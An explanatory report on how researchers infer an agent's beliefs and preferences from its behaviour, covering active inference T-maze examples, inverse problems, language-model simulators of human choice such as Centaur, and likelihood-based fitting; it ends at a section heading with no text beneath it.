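# Inferring an agent's generative model from its behaviour

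## What is an agent's generative model?

An agent's generative model is the set of probabilistic assumptions it acts on. These assumptions cover how facts the agent cannot see, called hidden states, cause its observations, how its actions change those states, and which outcomes it expects or prefers. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, define the model as a joint probability distribution over hidden states and the observations they cause. The model is called generative because it describes how causes produce observations, so the agent can use it to generate predictions of what it will observe next.

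An observer sees only what an agent does. A commuter who leaves for the station half an hour early may think the trains are unreliable or may simply hate being late, and the early departure doesn't show which. Inferring the model behind behaviour is a problem in computational neuroscience, cognitive science and decision theory. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* (Schwartenbeck and Friston, 2016) aims to describe patients by the beliefs and preferences that best explain their choices. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) mentions social understanding, learning by imitation and the interpretation of brain recordings as further uses. Much of the terminology comes from active inference, a theory in which perception and action both serve to maximise the evidence for the agent's generative model. Da Costa and colleagues, who work within that theory, regard finding the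 model as the key problem in simulating an agent.

### The parts of the model in a T-maze

Schwartenbeck and Friston explain the idea with a task small enough to write out in full. A rat starts in the middle of a T-shaped maze. Either the left or the right upper arm holds a reward, and the rat does not know which. The lower arm holds a cue that points to the correct side. The rat has two moves, and once it enters an upper arm, it must stay there. It therefore does best to visit the cue first and then the arm the cue points to. The task is still in regular use, and *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) includes a variant of it among three test environments.

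The rat can be in four places (middle, left arm, right arm, cue) and the reward can be on either side, which gives eight hidden states. The rat always knows where it is, so only the side of the reward is really hidden, but the model treats each combination of place and side as one state. There are seven possible observations: being in the middle, finding a reward or no reward in the left arm, the same in the right arm, and a cue that points left or right.

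The matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. Its seven rows are the observations and its eight columns are the hidden states. In the middle, the rat observes only that it is in the middle, whichever side the reward is on. At the cue, the observation always shows which side the reward is on. In the upper arms, the rat finds a reward with a high probability p in the correct arm and with probability 1 − p in the wrong one. *Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) simulates the same maze and sets p at 98%.

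The matrices B describe the effects of the four actions (go to the middle, the left arm, the right arm or the cue), with one matrix for each action. Each eight-by-eight matrix gives the probability of every next state from every current state. The action "go left" takes the rat to the left arm from the middle or the cue. It never changes the side of the reward, and it has no effect if the rat is already in the right arm.

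The vector C lists the agent's preferences as seven numbers. Schwartenbeck and Friston give a reward the value +4, an arm without a reward −4, and everything else 0. The scale is logarithmic because active inference writes a preference as a prior probability. The agent expects a reward e⁴ (about 55) times as strongly as a neutral outcome, and it acts to make that expectation come true. Most of decision theory instead uses a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action. The agents of Wu and colleagues choose actions to maximise the sum of such rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) remark in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that hardly any of the active inference literature deals with how to choose the preference distribution.

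The remaining part is what the rat believes before it has seen anything. Nehrer, Laursen and colleagues (2025) call these initial beliefs D in *Introducing ActiveInference.jl*, which describes software for building and fitting such agents. They also add a vector E for habits, which are standing inclinations towards certain courses of action. In the T-maze, the natural D is certainty about the starting place and even odds on which side holds the reward. D can have a large effect on behaviour. In one simulation by Friston and colleagues, the reward stayed on the same side after the first couple of trials, and the agent carried its experience over from trial to trial. For 20 trials it went to the cue first. After that, although its preferences had not changed, its initial beliefs favoured one side so strongly that it skipped the cue and went straight to the reward.

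A model with these parts is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard description of acting step by step when the state of the world is partly hidden. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. POMDPs can be used without active inference. Engineers and economists use them with ordinary rewards, and Wu and colleagues use one to model an animal that forages at two boxes.

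### How the agent updates beliefs and chooses policies

A belief, in this literature, is a probability distribution over hidden states. Da Costa and colleagues expressly separate it from belief in the everyday sense, so a rat or a program can have one without holding any opinion it could express. The agent revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(s | o) = P(o | s) × P(s) / P(o)

Here s is a hidden state and o an observation. P(s) is the belief before the observation, P(o | s) comes from the matrix A, and P(o) is the overall probability of the observation under the model. Suppose a rat thinks the left and right arms are equally likely to be correct. It tries the left arm and finds a reward. The probability that the left arm is correct becomes 0.98 × 0.5 / (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5), which is 0.98. If the rat had gone to the cue instead, it would have become certain which arm was correct.

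With two sides to consider, the sum in the denominator is trivial. In a large model it runs over every combination of hidden states and soon becomes impossible to compute. An active inference agent therefore works with an approximate belief q(s), and adjusts it until a quantity called the variational free energy is as small as possible:

F = Σₛ q(s) ln [ q(s) / P(o, s) ]

F is never less than −ln P(o), the "surprise" of the observation, and equals it exactly when q(s) is the belief given by Bayes' rule. In the example above, a rat that ignored the reward and stuck to even odds would have a free energy of 1.97 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). Moving the belief to 98% lowers the free energy to 0.69 nats, the minimum possible. An observer can also use P(o), which statisticians call the model evidence, to choose between candidate models.

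So much for what has already happened. To decide what to do next, the agent compares policies, which in active inference are planned sequences of actions. Friston and colleagues allow their agent ten of them, among them "cue, then left" and "left, then stay". Each receives a score, its expected free energy, which Nehrer and colleagues write in this form:

G(π) = − E[ ln q(s | o, π) − ln q(s | π) ] − E[ ln P(o | C) ]

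π is the policy and E an average over what the agent predicts will happen under it. The bracket on the left is the expected gain in information about the hidden states. The bracket on the right measures how well the predicted observations fit the preferences. Low scores are good, so the agent favours policies that are informative, or lead to outcomes it prefers, or both. Da Costa and colleagues arrange the quantity differently, as risk (the gap between predicted and preferred outcomes) plus ambiguity (how unclear the observations will be). The probability of a policy is then proportional to e^(−γG), where γ, the precision, sets how strictly the agent sticks to the best score.

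Friston and colleagues value a reward at +3 and its absence at −3. If we score the first move alone, an arm chosen without seeing the cue is equally likely to bring +3 or −3, so its expected value is 0. The cue's expected value is also 0, but it reveals with certainty which side the reward is on, a gain of 0.69 nats. Trying an arm reveals this almost with certainty, a gain of 0.60 nats, so the cue scores slightly higher. This agent would choose the cue only 1.1 times as often as the left arm at γ = 1, and nearly five times as often at γ = 16, a default setting in the software of Nehrer and colleagues. Once the cue has pointed left, the left arm has an expected value of 2.88 and the right arm −2.88, so left is clearly the better second move.

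These scores depend on how the modeller defines the hidden states. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use a smaller T-maze model in which the outcome in an arm is a coin toss that carries no information about any hidden state. The cue still yields 0.69 nats (one bit) but the arms yield nothing, and the agent is drawn to the cue much more strongly. Schwartenbeck and Friston say that defining the hidden states is the greatest challenge, and that filling in the matrices is easier.

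A visit to the cue also doesn't prove that the agent is minimising expected free energy. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025), a critique from microeconomics, argues that an agent that cares only about expected utility will also go to the cue, provided it sees the choice as one between two lotteries. Going to the cue and then following it is worth 2.88 on average, while going straight to an arm is worth 0. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (van de Laar, Koudahl and colleagues, 2022) lists several alternative planning objectives within active inference. It also points out that expected free energy, despite its name, does not have the general mathematical form of a variational free energy. An observer who fits an active inference model to behaviour is therefore assuming something about how the agent plans, in addition to what it believes and wants.

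### The world, the agent's model and the observer's model

Three things in this subject have similar names and often the same mathematical form. The generative process is how the world produces the agent's observations. The agent's generative model is what the agent assumes about that process. The observer's model is the statistical model that a researcher or program uses to predict the agent's actions.

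*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) describes both the process and the agent's model as POMDPs and notes that they generally differ, especially when the agent is new to its environment. In another T-maze simulation, Friston and colleagues kept the reward in the left arm for 32 trials and then moved it to the right. The agent went to the wrong arm four times before it returned to consulting the cue. During those four trials, its model still placed the reward on the left with high confidence. Experience does not always remove such differences. Nehrer and colleagues' agent started without knowing how often either arm gives a reward. It learned a probability of 0.94 for the left arm, where the true figure was 0.95, but learned nothing about the right arm because it never went there. Da Costa and colleagues also allow an agent's model to contain hidden states with no counterpart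 in the world.

The rat uses cues and rewards to infer which side the reward is on, while the observer uses the rat's choices to infer the rat's model. To predict those choices, the observer has to work out what a rat with given beliefs and preferences would do, so the observer's model contains a candidate for the rat's model. Schwartenbeck and Friston call the agent's model "subjective" and the observer's "objective", and describe the approach as meta-Bayesian, since the observer makes inferences about how the agent makes inferences. The term "objective" is slightly misleading, because the observer's model is also a set of assumptions and can be wrong.

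Wu and colleagues use φ for the parameters of the world and θ for the parameters the agent assumes. In their foraging task, food appears in the first box with probability 0.15 at each time step, but the simulated animal assumes the probability is 0.2. The observer knows φ from setting up the experiment and tries to infer θ, including the agent's mistaken assumptions.

### The inverse problem

The inverse of planning is to find the model an agent acted on, given a record of what it observed and did. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) formalises this as finding the most probable parameters θ of an agent that solves a POMDP, using only data measurable from its behaviour. Those data never include the agent's beliefs, and they may not include all of its observations, because an experimenter cannot measure the noise in an animal's senses. A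 solution includes the parameters and an estimate of what the agent believed at each moment. The observer tests a candidate solution by calculating how probable it makes the recorded choices.

Several research traditions have worked on parts of this problem, each taking a different part of the agent's model as given. The table follows Wu and colleagues' division.

| Problem | What is known | What is sought |
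|---|---|---|
| Planning | The agent's model, preferences included | Its actions |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Its behaviour, and how the world responds to actions | Its reward function |
| Inverse optimal control | Its behaviour and its reward function | Its assumptions about how the world changes and how observations arise |
| Joint recovery | Its behaviour and the general structure of the task | Its assumptions and its reward function together |

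The labels are not settled. For instance, *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (2023) uses "inverse optimal control" for a method that recovers both an agent's costs and its uncertainty about what it perceives, which would fall under joint recovery in the table.

An observer's assumptions affect what they infer. Suppose a rat ignores the cue and runs to the left arm on every trial. An observer who assumes the rat thinks the reward is equally likely on either side must explain this by its preferences, and may conclude that it likes the left arm for its own sake. An observer who assumes the rat wants only the reward must explain the same behaviour by its beliefs, and may conclude that it is sure the reward is on the left. Joint recovery assumes neither, so it leaves both explanations open, but it is harder. Schwartenbeck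 and Friston warn that inverse problems of this kind are usually ill posed, meaning that many models can account for the same choices.

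## Why would simulating an agent depend on finding its model?

In the discussion section of their 2020 paper, Da Costa and colleagues argue that even a programmer who only wants to simulate complex behaviour realistically has to solve the inverse problem of finding the agent's generative model, despite its many possible answers. They add that finding the right model is arguably the key challenge for data analysis in general.

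### The argument in steps

They come to this from a question about the brain. Active inference includes a process theory, a hypothesis about how neurons might carry out the calculations, and the process theory predicts electrical responses that experimenters can measure. The predictions depend on which generative model the animal or person uses in the task. An experimenter therefore has to find that model first, by comparing candidates against the subject's choices. The argument then becomes general, and runs roughly as follows:

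1. An agent represents its surroundings with a generative model, which includes its preferences.
2. Its beliefs follow from the model and its observations, because it minimises variational free energy. Its actions follow from the model and its beliefs, because it minimises expected free energy.
3. Anyone who has the model can therefore compute the agent's beliefs and actions.
4. The equations for step 2 already exist for the usual kinds of model, but the model of a particular agent is generally unknown.
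5. Researchers can write a model by hand when the behaviour is simple, but not when it is complex and the agent lives in a real environment.
6. Simulating complex agents therefore requires a general method of finding an agent's model from its behaviour.

Da Costa and colleagues describe the aim as finding the model with the greatest evidence given the available data, but the agent and the observer have different data. If the theory is right, an agent's model tends towards high evidence given what the agent observes, whereas the observer wants the model that best accounts for what the agent does. These models differ when a rat has false beliefs about its maze, and an observer who gave the simulated rat a more accurate model of the maze would predict its behaviour worse.

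Two later papers state the premises more strongly. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, write that an agent's internal activity and actions are "a function of and only of the generative model". Simulating intelligent behaviour is then a matter of choosing the right model, which they regard as an open problem. They are interested in artificial agents that could learn what people want by inferring people's models. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, write that all differences in behaviour are explicit in differences between world models. *Synthetic Spatial Foraging With Active Inference in a Geocaching Task* likewise treats specifying a suitable model as the main difficulty, rather than devising a scheme for optimal behaviour.

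### What a simulation needs besides the model

Step 3 leaves out the fact that a simulated agent's beliefs are usually approximate, and that there are several approximations to choose from. Da Costa and colleagues say that each one gives different belief updates and different simulated brain responses. For example, an approximation that treats hidden states as independent cannot represent a 50% chance that two trains will both be late and a 50% chance that both will be on time. Da Costa and colleagues consider the marginal approximation the most biologically plausible at present, but they would still compare the alternatives once they had found the model.

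A simulation also needs a rule that turns scores into actions. In the 2020 paper, for each action, the agent adds up the probabilities of all the policies that begin with it, then takes the action with the highest total. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues allow this, but recommend drawing an action at random, in proportion to its probability, when the aim is to model behavioural data. Even in the T-maze, two agents with the same beliefs and preferences behave differently under these two rules. If we score the first move alone, as in the previous section, an agent that always takes the best action goes to the cue every time, while one that draws at random goes there on only about 71% of trials, even when the precision γ is 16.

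If we count the approximation, the action rule and γ as parts of the model, then behaviour does depend only on the model, but the observer has more to find. For some models, the equations do not exist yet. Da Costa and colleagues mention that their process theory does not cover Markov decision trees and Boltzmann machines, which other researchers use to describe learning and decisions. The number of possible policies also becomes a problem in a complex model, and they doubt that their present method of discarding unpromising ones will be enough. They suggest stacking models that work at different timescales, so that the agent searches several short decision trees instead of one very deep one.

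Finally, a simulated agent needs an environment that responds to its actions. In a laboratory task, the experimenter wrote the rules and can supply that environment. To simulate a person going about an ordinary day, somebody has to model the person's environment as well as the person.

### How much does it say that behaviour follows from a model?

Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues claim that active inference is universal, meaning that any agent that learns to maximise reward (a reinforcement learning agent) and meets their assumptions behaves exactly like an active inference agent with some set of predictions and preferences. They assume that the agent and its environment evolve together as a random process, that the set of possible histories is countable, and that a sufficiently detailed description of the environment determines everything the agent observes and does. They justify the last assumption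 by noting that people are large enough to obey classical mechanics.

The derivation is short. Leaving out the agent's past, which appears in every term, the result is:

−ln P(a) = E[ ln P(s | a) − ln P(s, o) ]

Here a is the agent's future actions, s is the whole course of events outside it, and o is everything it observes. The average is over what happens when the agent does a, and the right-hand side is the expected free energy. Because s determines both o and a, P(s, o) equals P(s), and P(s | a) equals P(s)/P(a) for any course of events in which the agent does a. The bracket therefore equals −ln P(a) for any agent. If a rat goes left on nine trials out of ten, going left has an expected free energy of 0.11 nats and going right 2.30 nats. These values are the same whether the rat is hungry, follows a cue or has a stiff leg.

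This works because the paper defines an agent's preference for a course of events as P(s, o), the probability that it will happen. By this definition, a commuter who usually misses the train prefers to miss it. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues also say that they do not consider the agent's representations, so their result does not support step 1 of the argument, that agents have internal models. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues call it a tautology that the most likely behaviour maximises the evidence for a generative model.

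Step 2 cannot be false in this universal form, so it predicts nothing. It rules out some behaviour only once the observer restricts which models are allowed. For example, a T-maze model with eight hidden states and fixed matrices, preferences and initial beliefs cannot produce a rat that tends to follow the cue on Mondays and go against it on Tuesdays.

The decision rule is one of these restrictions, as a simulation by Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues shows. In their T-maze, one arm pays $1,000 and the other takes $1,000 away, and the agent has two moves. The active inference agent visits the cue and then collects $1,000. An agent that maximises the expected reward of its next move has no reason to prefer the cue, since every place is worth $0 on average. When the researchers changed this agent's rewards slightly, charging it $1 for staying in the middle and counting the loss as $1,001, it behaved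 exactly like the active inference agent. They still prefer active inference, because tuning rewards by hand becomes impractical in complex environments. That is a good reason for an engineer building an agent, but an observer cannot use it to work out which rule an existing agent follows.

### Copying behaviour directly

Even if the right model is enough to simulate an agent, it may not be necessary. A program could learn to produce the same actions in the same circumstances without anyone working out what the agent believes or wants. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, compare this with AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins without modelling how they fold. They argue that a simulator of human participants would be valuable even if it explained nothing.

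The most ambitious attempt so far is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Their dataset, Psych-101, records 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 psychological experiments, with each participant's session written out as text. It includes gambling, memory, learning and planning tasks. They then fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, training it further on this narrower set of data to predict the choices. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained only new ones, amounting to 0.15% of the total, which took about five days on a single graphics processor. In this report's terms, Centaur is an observer's model that contains no explicit candidate for the agent's model.

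Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing. Centaur received the text of a session up to a choice and assigned probabilities to what the person would do next. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per response, where lower is better. The last three rows come from experiments that were not in the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive models |
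|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A known task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three options, after training on similar tasks with two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, against 57% for the cognitive models, which psychologists designed for particular tasks. Centaur beat these models in all but one experiment. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because Binz and colleagues fitted each one with a single set of parameters for all participants. Namazova and colleagues point out that researchers normally fit such models to each person separately. The cognitive model used for the three-option task had been fitted to a two-option task, and it did little better than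 guessing, which would score 1.10.

### What critics found

Predicting someone's next choice is easier than simulating their behaviour. Suppose a participant chooses between two slot machines a hundred times, and halfway through, the better machine becomes the worse one. The participant notices and switches at trial 55. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice is right for 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if we use the same rule to generate the choices, it never switches.

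Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur for this weakness by feeding its own choices back to it. In the slot-machine task, it predicted choices better than Llama but adapted less well to the reversal when it played alone, and in some runs it chose the same machine throughout. The choices it predicted came from a simulated learner, not from people, so this result is limited evidence about human behaviour. The second test used human data from the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have six free choices ahead of them than when they have one. Centaur predicted these choices about as well as a cognitive model did, but it did not show the same difference in exploration when it played alone. It also made many more errors than people in a card-sorting test that was not in its training data.

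Binz and colleagues had run Centaur on the horizon task themselves, with a more favourable result. It scored 54.12 points on average, compared with 52.78 for people, and sought out uncertain options about as much as they did. Binz and colleagues compared total rewards and an estimated tendency to explore, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how the share of good choices changed with the number of trials left. A simulator can match people's total rewards and still get the pattern across trials wrong. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes data from models like Centaur as often hard to distinguish from human behaviour, though it recommends checking any such simulator continually against new human data.

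Xie and Zhu (2025) make a second criticism in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They attribute much of Centaur's advantage to regularities in the sequence of choices, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate. Centaur still did better than the cognitive models when they gave it no psychological task. It did worse in other tests, where they removed the history of choices.

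Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. Without the instructions, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four. With only the choices left, it beat them on two. When they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, Centaur largely ignored the order. They conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. The last test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rest of the text showed a participant who was plainly not answering J every time, and a good predictor of that participant ought to ignore the order. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it made some use of the missing information.

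In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) examined the shortcut more thoroughly. They trained fourteen language models of different sizes on Psych-101 and withheld parts of the text in 27 experiments. Hiding the content of the stimuli and feedback but keeping the choices removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned and left them worse than chance. A history of choices alone therefore can't account for how well models of this type predict. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the shortcut charge, although it comes from new models trained on the same data as Centaur, not from Centaur itself. Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could predict new participants as well as their 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur, though larger models still did better on new experiments.

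Other critics question whether good predictions would tell psychologists anything. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues object that Centaur is free of the most basic constraints on human cognition, and so behaves in wildly implausible ways when an experimenter gives it absurd instructions. They argue that even if it behaved like a person in those cases, predicting behaviour would not explain it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also disputes the inference that a model shares the mechanisms of human cognition because it reproduces human behaviour. According to *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), Centaur receives the beginning of a story about a person in an experiment and predicts how the story continues, rather than taking part in the experiment itself.

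These objections apply to Centaur as a theory of the mind more than to whether copying can work as simulation. Oh and Gobet accept that models like theirs are not theories, since they commit to no mechanism. They propose a more modest use, which is to estimate how much of the behaviour in an experiment anyone could predict. The estimate would also help people who try to recover models see how far a candidate falls short of the best possible prediction.

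### Copying one person

Centaur learned from many people at once, but a simulation of a particular agent has to capture what distinguishes that agent from others. Researchers call a simulation of one individual a "digital twin". Some twins are language models given a written description of the person or the person's answers to questionnaires. Psych-101 is not much help in building a twin, because it does not link the same participants across tasks.

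Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, collected a dataset that does. Their 591 participants made 261,551 valid decisions in twelve tasks of four types: slot machines, risky or delayed rewards, learning categories and values, and social games. The researchers assigned each participant three tasks from each of two types. They trained a language model, Cross-Centaur, to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's record in another, and tested it on people who were not in the training data.

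Cross-Centaur outperformed the competing models on every type of task. In the slot-machine tasks, with evidence from a different type of task, its negative log-likelihood was 0.787 (lower is better), compared with 0.828 for Centaur and 0.883 for Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model. In the social games, the figures were 1.160, 1.204 and 1.181 respectively. Averaged over all eight combinations of task type and evidence, Cross-Centaur gave a person's actual choice a probability about 6% higher than Centaur did and about 4% higher than Qwen3-14B did. These are relative differences, so a probability of 50% would become 53% or 52%.

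Centaur did worse than Qwen3-14B on everything except the slot machines, so training on a large number of people doesn't guarantee better predictions about how one person will behave from task to task. Asano and colleagues checked that Cross-Centaur's gains depended on giving it the right person's record, so it had learned something about individuals, but the improvement was small. The test was also easier than simulating a person from scratch, because for each prediction the model had the person's earlier choices in the new task as well as the record from the old one. Centaur had passed the same kind of test before it failed to behave like people when run on its own.

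### What each route gives

Copying already predicts choices in a familiar kind of experiment better than most models that psychologists have written. So step 6 of the argument is too strong if simulation only means reproducing behaviour. But Da Costa and colleagues also want to simulate belief updating, and the case for finding the model is much better there. A recovered model of the rat gives a probability for each side of the maze at every moment, which an experimenter can compare with recordings from the rat's brain.

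Copying models contain information beyond the choices they predict. Binz and colleagues used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans of 94 people doing a planning task, and it predicted them better than Llama's internal activity or the variables of a conventional cognitive model did. Asano and colleagues found that Cross-Centaur's internal states carried information about people's tendencies. But nothing in a language model's activity is labelled as a belief about the left arm, so researchers have to work out what the activity represents, which is a new inverse problem.

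A recovered model also lets an experimenter change an agent's beliefs and preferences separately. If all the preferences of the T-maze agent from the previous section are set to zero, its first move stays the same, because it only went to the cue for information. After the cue, the agent has nothing left to learn and nothing it wants, so every second move is equally good. The model predicts a rat that reads the cue and then doesn't follow it. Changing only the initial beliefs can instead make the agent skip the cue, as in the earlier simulation. With a copying model, an experimenter can edit the description of the task, but there is no separate setting for what the simulated person believes or wants. These predictions are only as good as the recovered model. If the observer has mistaken a belief for a preference, changing the preference will give the wrong answer.

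A model that copies behaviour can also help researchers find an explicit model. Binz and colleagues showed this with an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by four experts. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Written as a formula, this scored 181.7 on a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and for which lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not, and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A new formula that took a weighted average of the two considerations scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur, and is easy to interpret. It describes a rule for choosing, though,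 and not a full generative model with hidden states.

The difference between the routes matters most when someone wants to help the agent and not just predict it. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues propose artificial agents that infer a person's model in order to act on the person's preferences, though they note that agents able to represent others whose models differ from their own have yet to be developed. A system that has only copied a commuter's behaviour will predict both missed and caught trains, but cannot tell which the commuter wanted. A system that models beliefs and preferences separately could tell, provided it did not define preferences as whatever usually happens.

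## How is a guess about the model tested against behaviour?

An observer can test a guess about an agent's beliefs and preferences by calculating how probable the agent's choices would be if the guess were correct. In *Observing the Observer (I)*, Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010) developed a general form of this method for experiments on learning and decision-making. In a companion paper, they applied it to simulated and real reaction times from a task in which people learn associations.

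### From observations to a score

Daunizeau and colleagues split the observer's model into two parts. The perceptual model contains the agent's assumptions about how hidden states cause observations. The response model connects the resulting beliefs to something an experimenter can measure, which may be a choice, a reaction time or a brain signal. The agent's preferences go into the response model as a loss function, which gives the cost ℓ(a, s) of taking action a when the hidden state is s. For choices, the method has five steps:

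1. Choose a candidate perceptual model, P(o, s | θ) = P(o | s, θ) × P(s | θ). Here θ stands for the numbers the agent is supposed to assume, such as the reliability of a cue.
2. Run the agent's inference on the observations the agent received. This gives a belief qₜ(s) for each trial t.
3. Calculate the expected loss of each available action under that belief: Rₜ(a) = Σₛ qₜ(s) ℓ(a, s).
4. Turn the expected losses into probabilities with a softmax rule: Pₜ(a) = exp(−γRₜ(a)) / Σ exp(−γRₜ(b)), where the sum runs over every available action b.
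5. Multiply the probabilities of the actions the agent took: L = P₁(a₁) × P₂(a₂) × … × P_T(a_T).

L is the likelihood of the behaviour. Observers usually work with its logarithm, because the product of probabilities soon becomes tiny and taking logarithms turns it into a sum.

A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the smallest expected loss, so a single departure would reduce L to zero. The softmax rule allows for mistakes and makes them more likely when two actions are almost equally good. The inverse temperature γ has the same role as the precision in active inference, and at γ = 0 all actions are equally likely. To score an active inference agent, the observer replaces expected loss with expected free energy.

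L includes the probabilities of the agent's actions but not those of its observations. In a gambling experiment, for instance, the slot machine's program sets the probability of a win after each choice, whatever the player believes. Including that probability would therefore multiply the score of every guess by the same factor, as Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues note for such a task in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026).

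Daunizeau and colleagues call this approach meta-Bayesian because the observer makes inferences about the agent's inferences. Each new guess about θ leads to different beliefs, so the program has to recompute the agent's beliefs over its entire history. This makes fitting much slower than simulating, which needs only one such run.

### An example with a cue

Suppose a rat in the T-maze has visited the cue and must now choose an arm. It believes the cue is correct with probability p. Before it saw the cue, it thought the reward was equally likely to be in either arm, so by Bayes' rule it now believes with probability p that the reward is in the arm the cue points to. A reward is worth +c to the rat and no reward is worth −c, and γ is 1.

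Following the cue is worth pc − (1 − p)c on average, which is (2p − 1)c. Going against the cue is worth −(2p − 1)c. An active inference agent also values information, but either arm would tell it just as much about where the reward was, so the two information terms are equal and cancel. The softmax rule then gives:

P(follow the cue) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(2p − 1)c))

For p = 0.9 and c = 1, the probability of following the cue is 0.832. If the rat follows the cue on 17 trials out of 20, the log-likelihood of its choices is 17 × ln 0.832 + 3 × ln 0.168, or −8.48. The likelihood is about 0.0002. Any particular sequence of 20 uncertain choices is improbable, so this figure is useful only in comparison with the figures for other guesses. The table gives these for several values of p, with c fixed at 1.

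| Assumed p | Probability of following the cue | Log-likelihood of 17 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | −13.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.599 | −11.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.690 | −9.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.769 | −8.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.832 | −8.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.881 | −8.54 |

The rat's choices are about 220 times more probable if it thinks the cue is right 90% of the time than if it thinks the cue is worthless. But they hardly distinguish a rat that thinks the cue is right 90% of the time from one that thinks it is always right.

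The calculation is short because this rat's estimate of p never changes. Suppose instead that the rat learns by counting, much as the agents of Nehrer and colleagues do, and starts as if the cue had been right nine times and wrong once. After two misleading cues, its estimate of p falls from 0.9 to 9/12, or 0.75, and the probability that it follows the next cue falls to 0.731. An observer who recorded the rat's choices but not what it found in the arms would still be using 0.832, so step 2 needs the agent's actual observations.

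What we can infer about p also depends on the response rule. Ostwald and colleagues distinguish an agent's decision, which is internal, from its action, which the experimenter sees. In their models the action differs from the decision with a fixed probability τ, for example because a participant presses the wrong button. If we apply this rule to the rat and assume that it always decides on the arm it thinks more likely, it follows the cue with probability 1 − τ for every p above 0.5. With τ = 0.15 the log-likelihood is −8.45, slightly better than any row of the table, but we can now infer only that p is above 0.5. Under the softmax rule, we can estimate p from the same 20 choices, because a rat with more confidence in the cue makes fewer mistakes.

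### Estimating the parameters

The simplest way to choose among values of θ is maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed choices most probable. In the cue example, that value is p = 0.93, which makes the probability of following the cue equal to 17/20. For larger models, the best values can't be calculated directly like this, so a program searches for them step by step.

A single best value of p doesn't show how uncertain the estimate may be. The rat followed the cue in 17 of 20 trials, which by the usual criterion gives a 95% range for p of about 0.66 to 1. If it had followed the cue in 170 of 200 trials, the range would still run from 0.84 to 1. More trials narrow the range less than one might expect because the probability of following the cue changes slowly as p approaches 1.

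Observers can include what they already know about the parameters as a prior. If every p between 0.5 and 1 is equally plausible before the experiment, Bayes' rule gives an average estimate of 0.86 after the 20 trials. This is lower than the maximum likelihood value because many smaller values of p also fit quite well. Daunizeau and colleagues recommend priors mainly because different combinations of beliefs and preferences can explain the same choices. A prior can favour one of these combinations, but the answer then depends partly on the observer's assumptions.

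With several parameters, the exact calculation usually becomes impossible, as it did for the agent's own beliefs. Variational methods deal with it in the same way. The observer adopts an approximate distribution r(θ) and adjusts it to minimise

F = Σ r(θ) ln [ r(θ) / P(a₁…a_T, θ) ]

where the sum runs over possible values of θ (and becomes an integral if θ is continuous). This is the variational free energy again, with the agent's actions in place of observations and its parameters in place of hidden states. Daunizeau and colleagues thus minimise a free energy twice, once on the agent's behalf and once on their own. The main alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling, which draws a large number of parameter values in proportion to their probability. Nehrer and colleagues explain that sampling is slower but needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and that it is the more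 common choice in cognitive science.

The experimenter's own uncertainty also affects their estimate of how uncertain the agent is. Suppose a person is 90% sure that a quantity lies within a certain interval, and the experimenter can only estimate where the middle of that interval is. Daunizeau and colleagues show that the experimenter's best estimate of the person's belief is then wider than the belief itself. With better data, the estimate narrows towards the true width. A confident person may therefore appear unsure because the experimenter has measured them badly.

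### Designing an experiment that reveals the parameters

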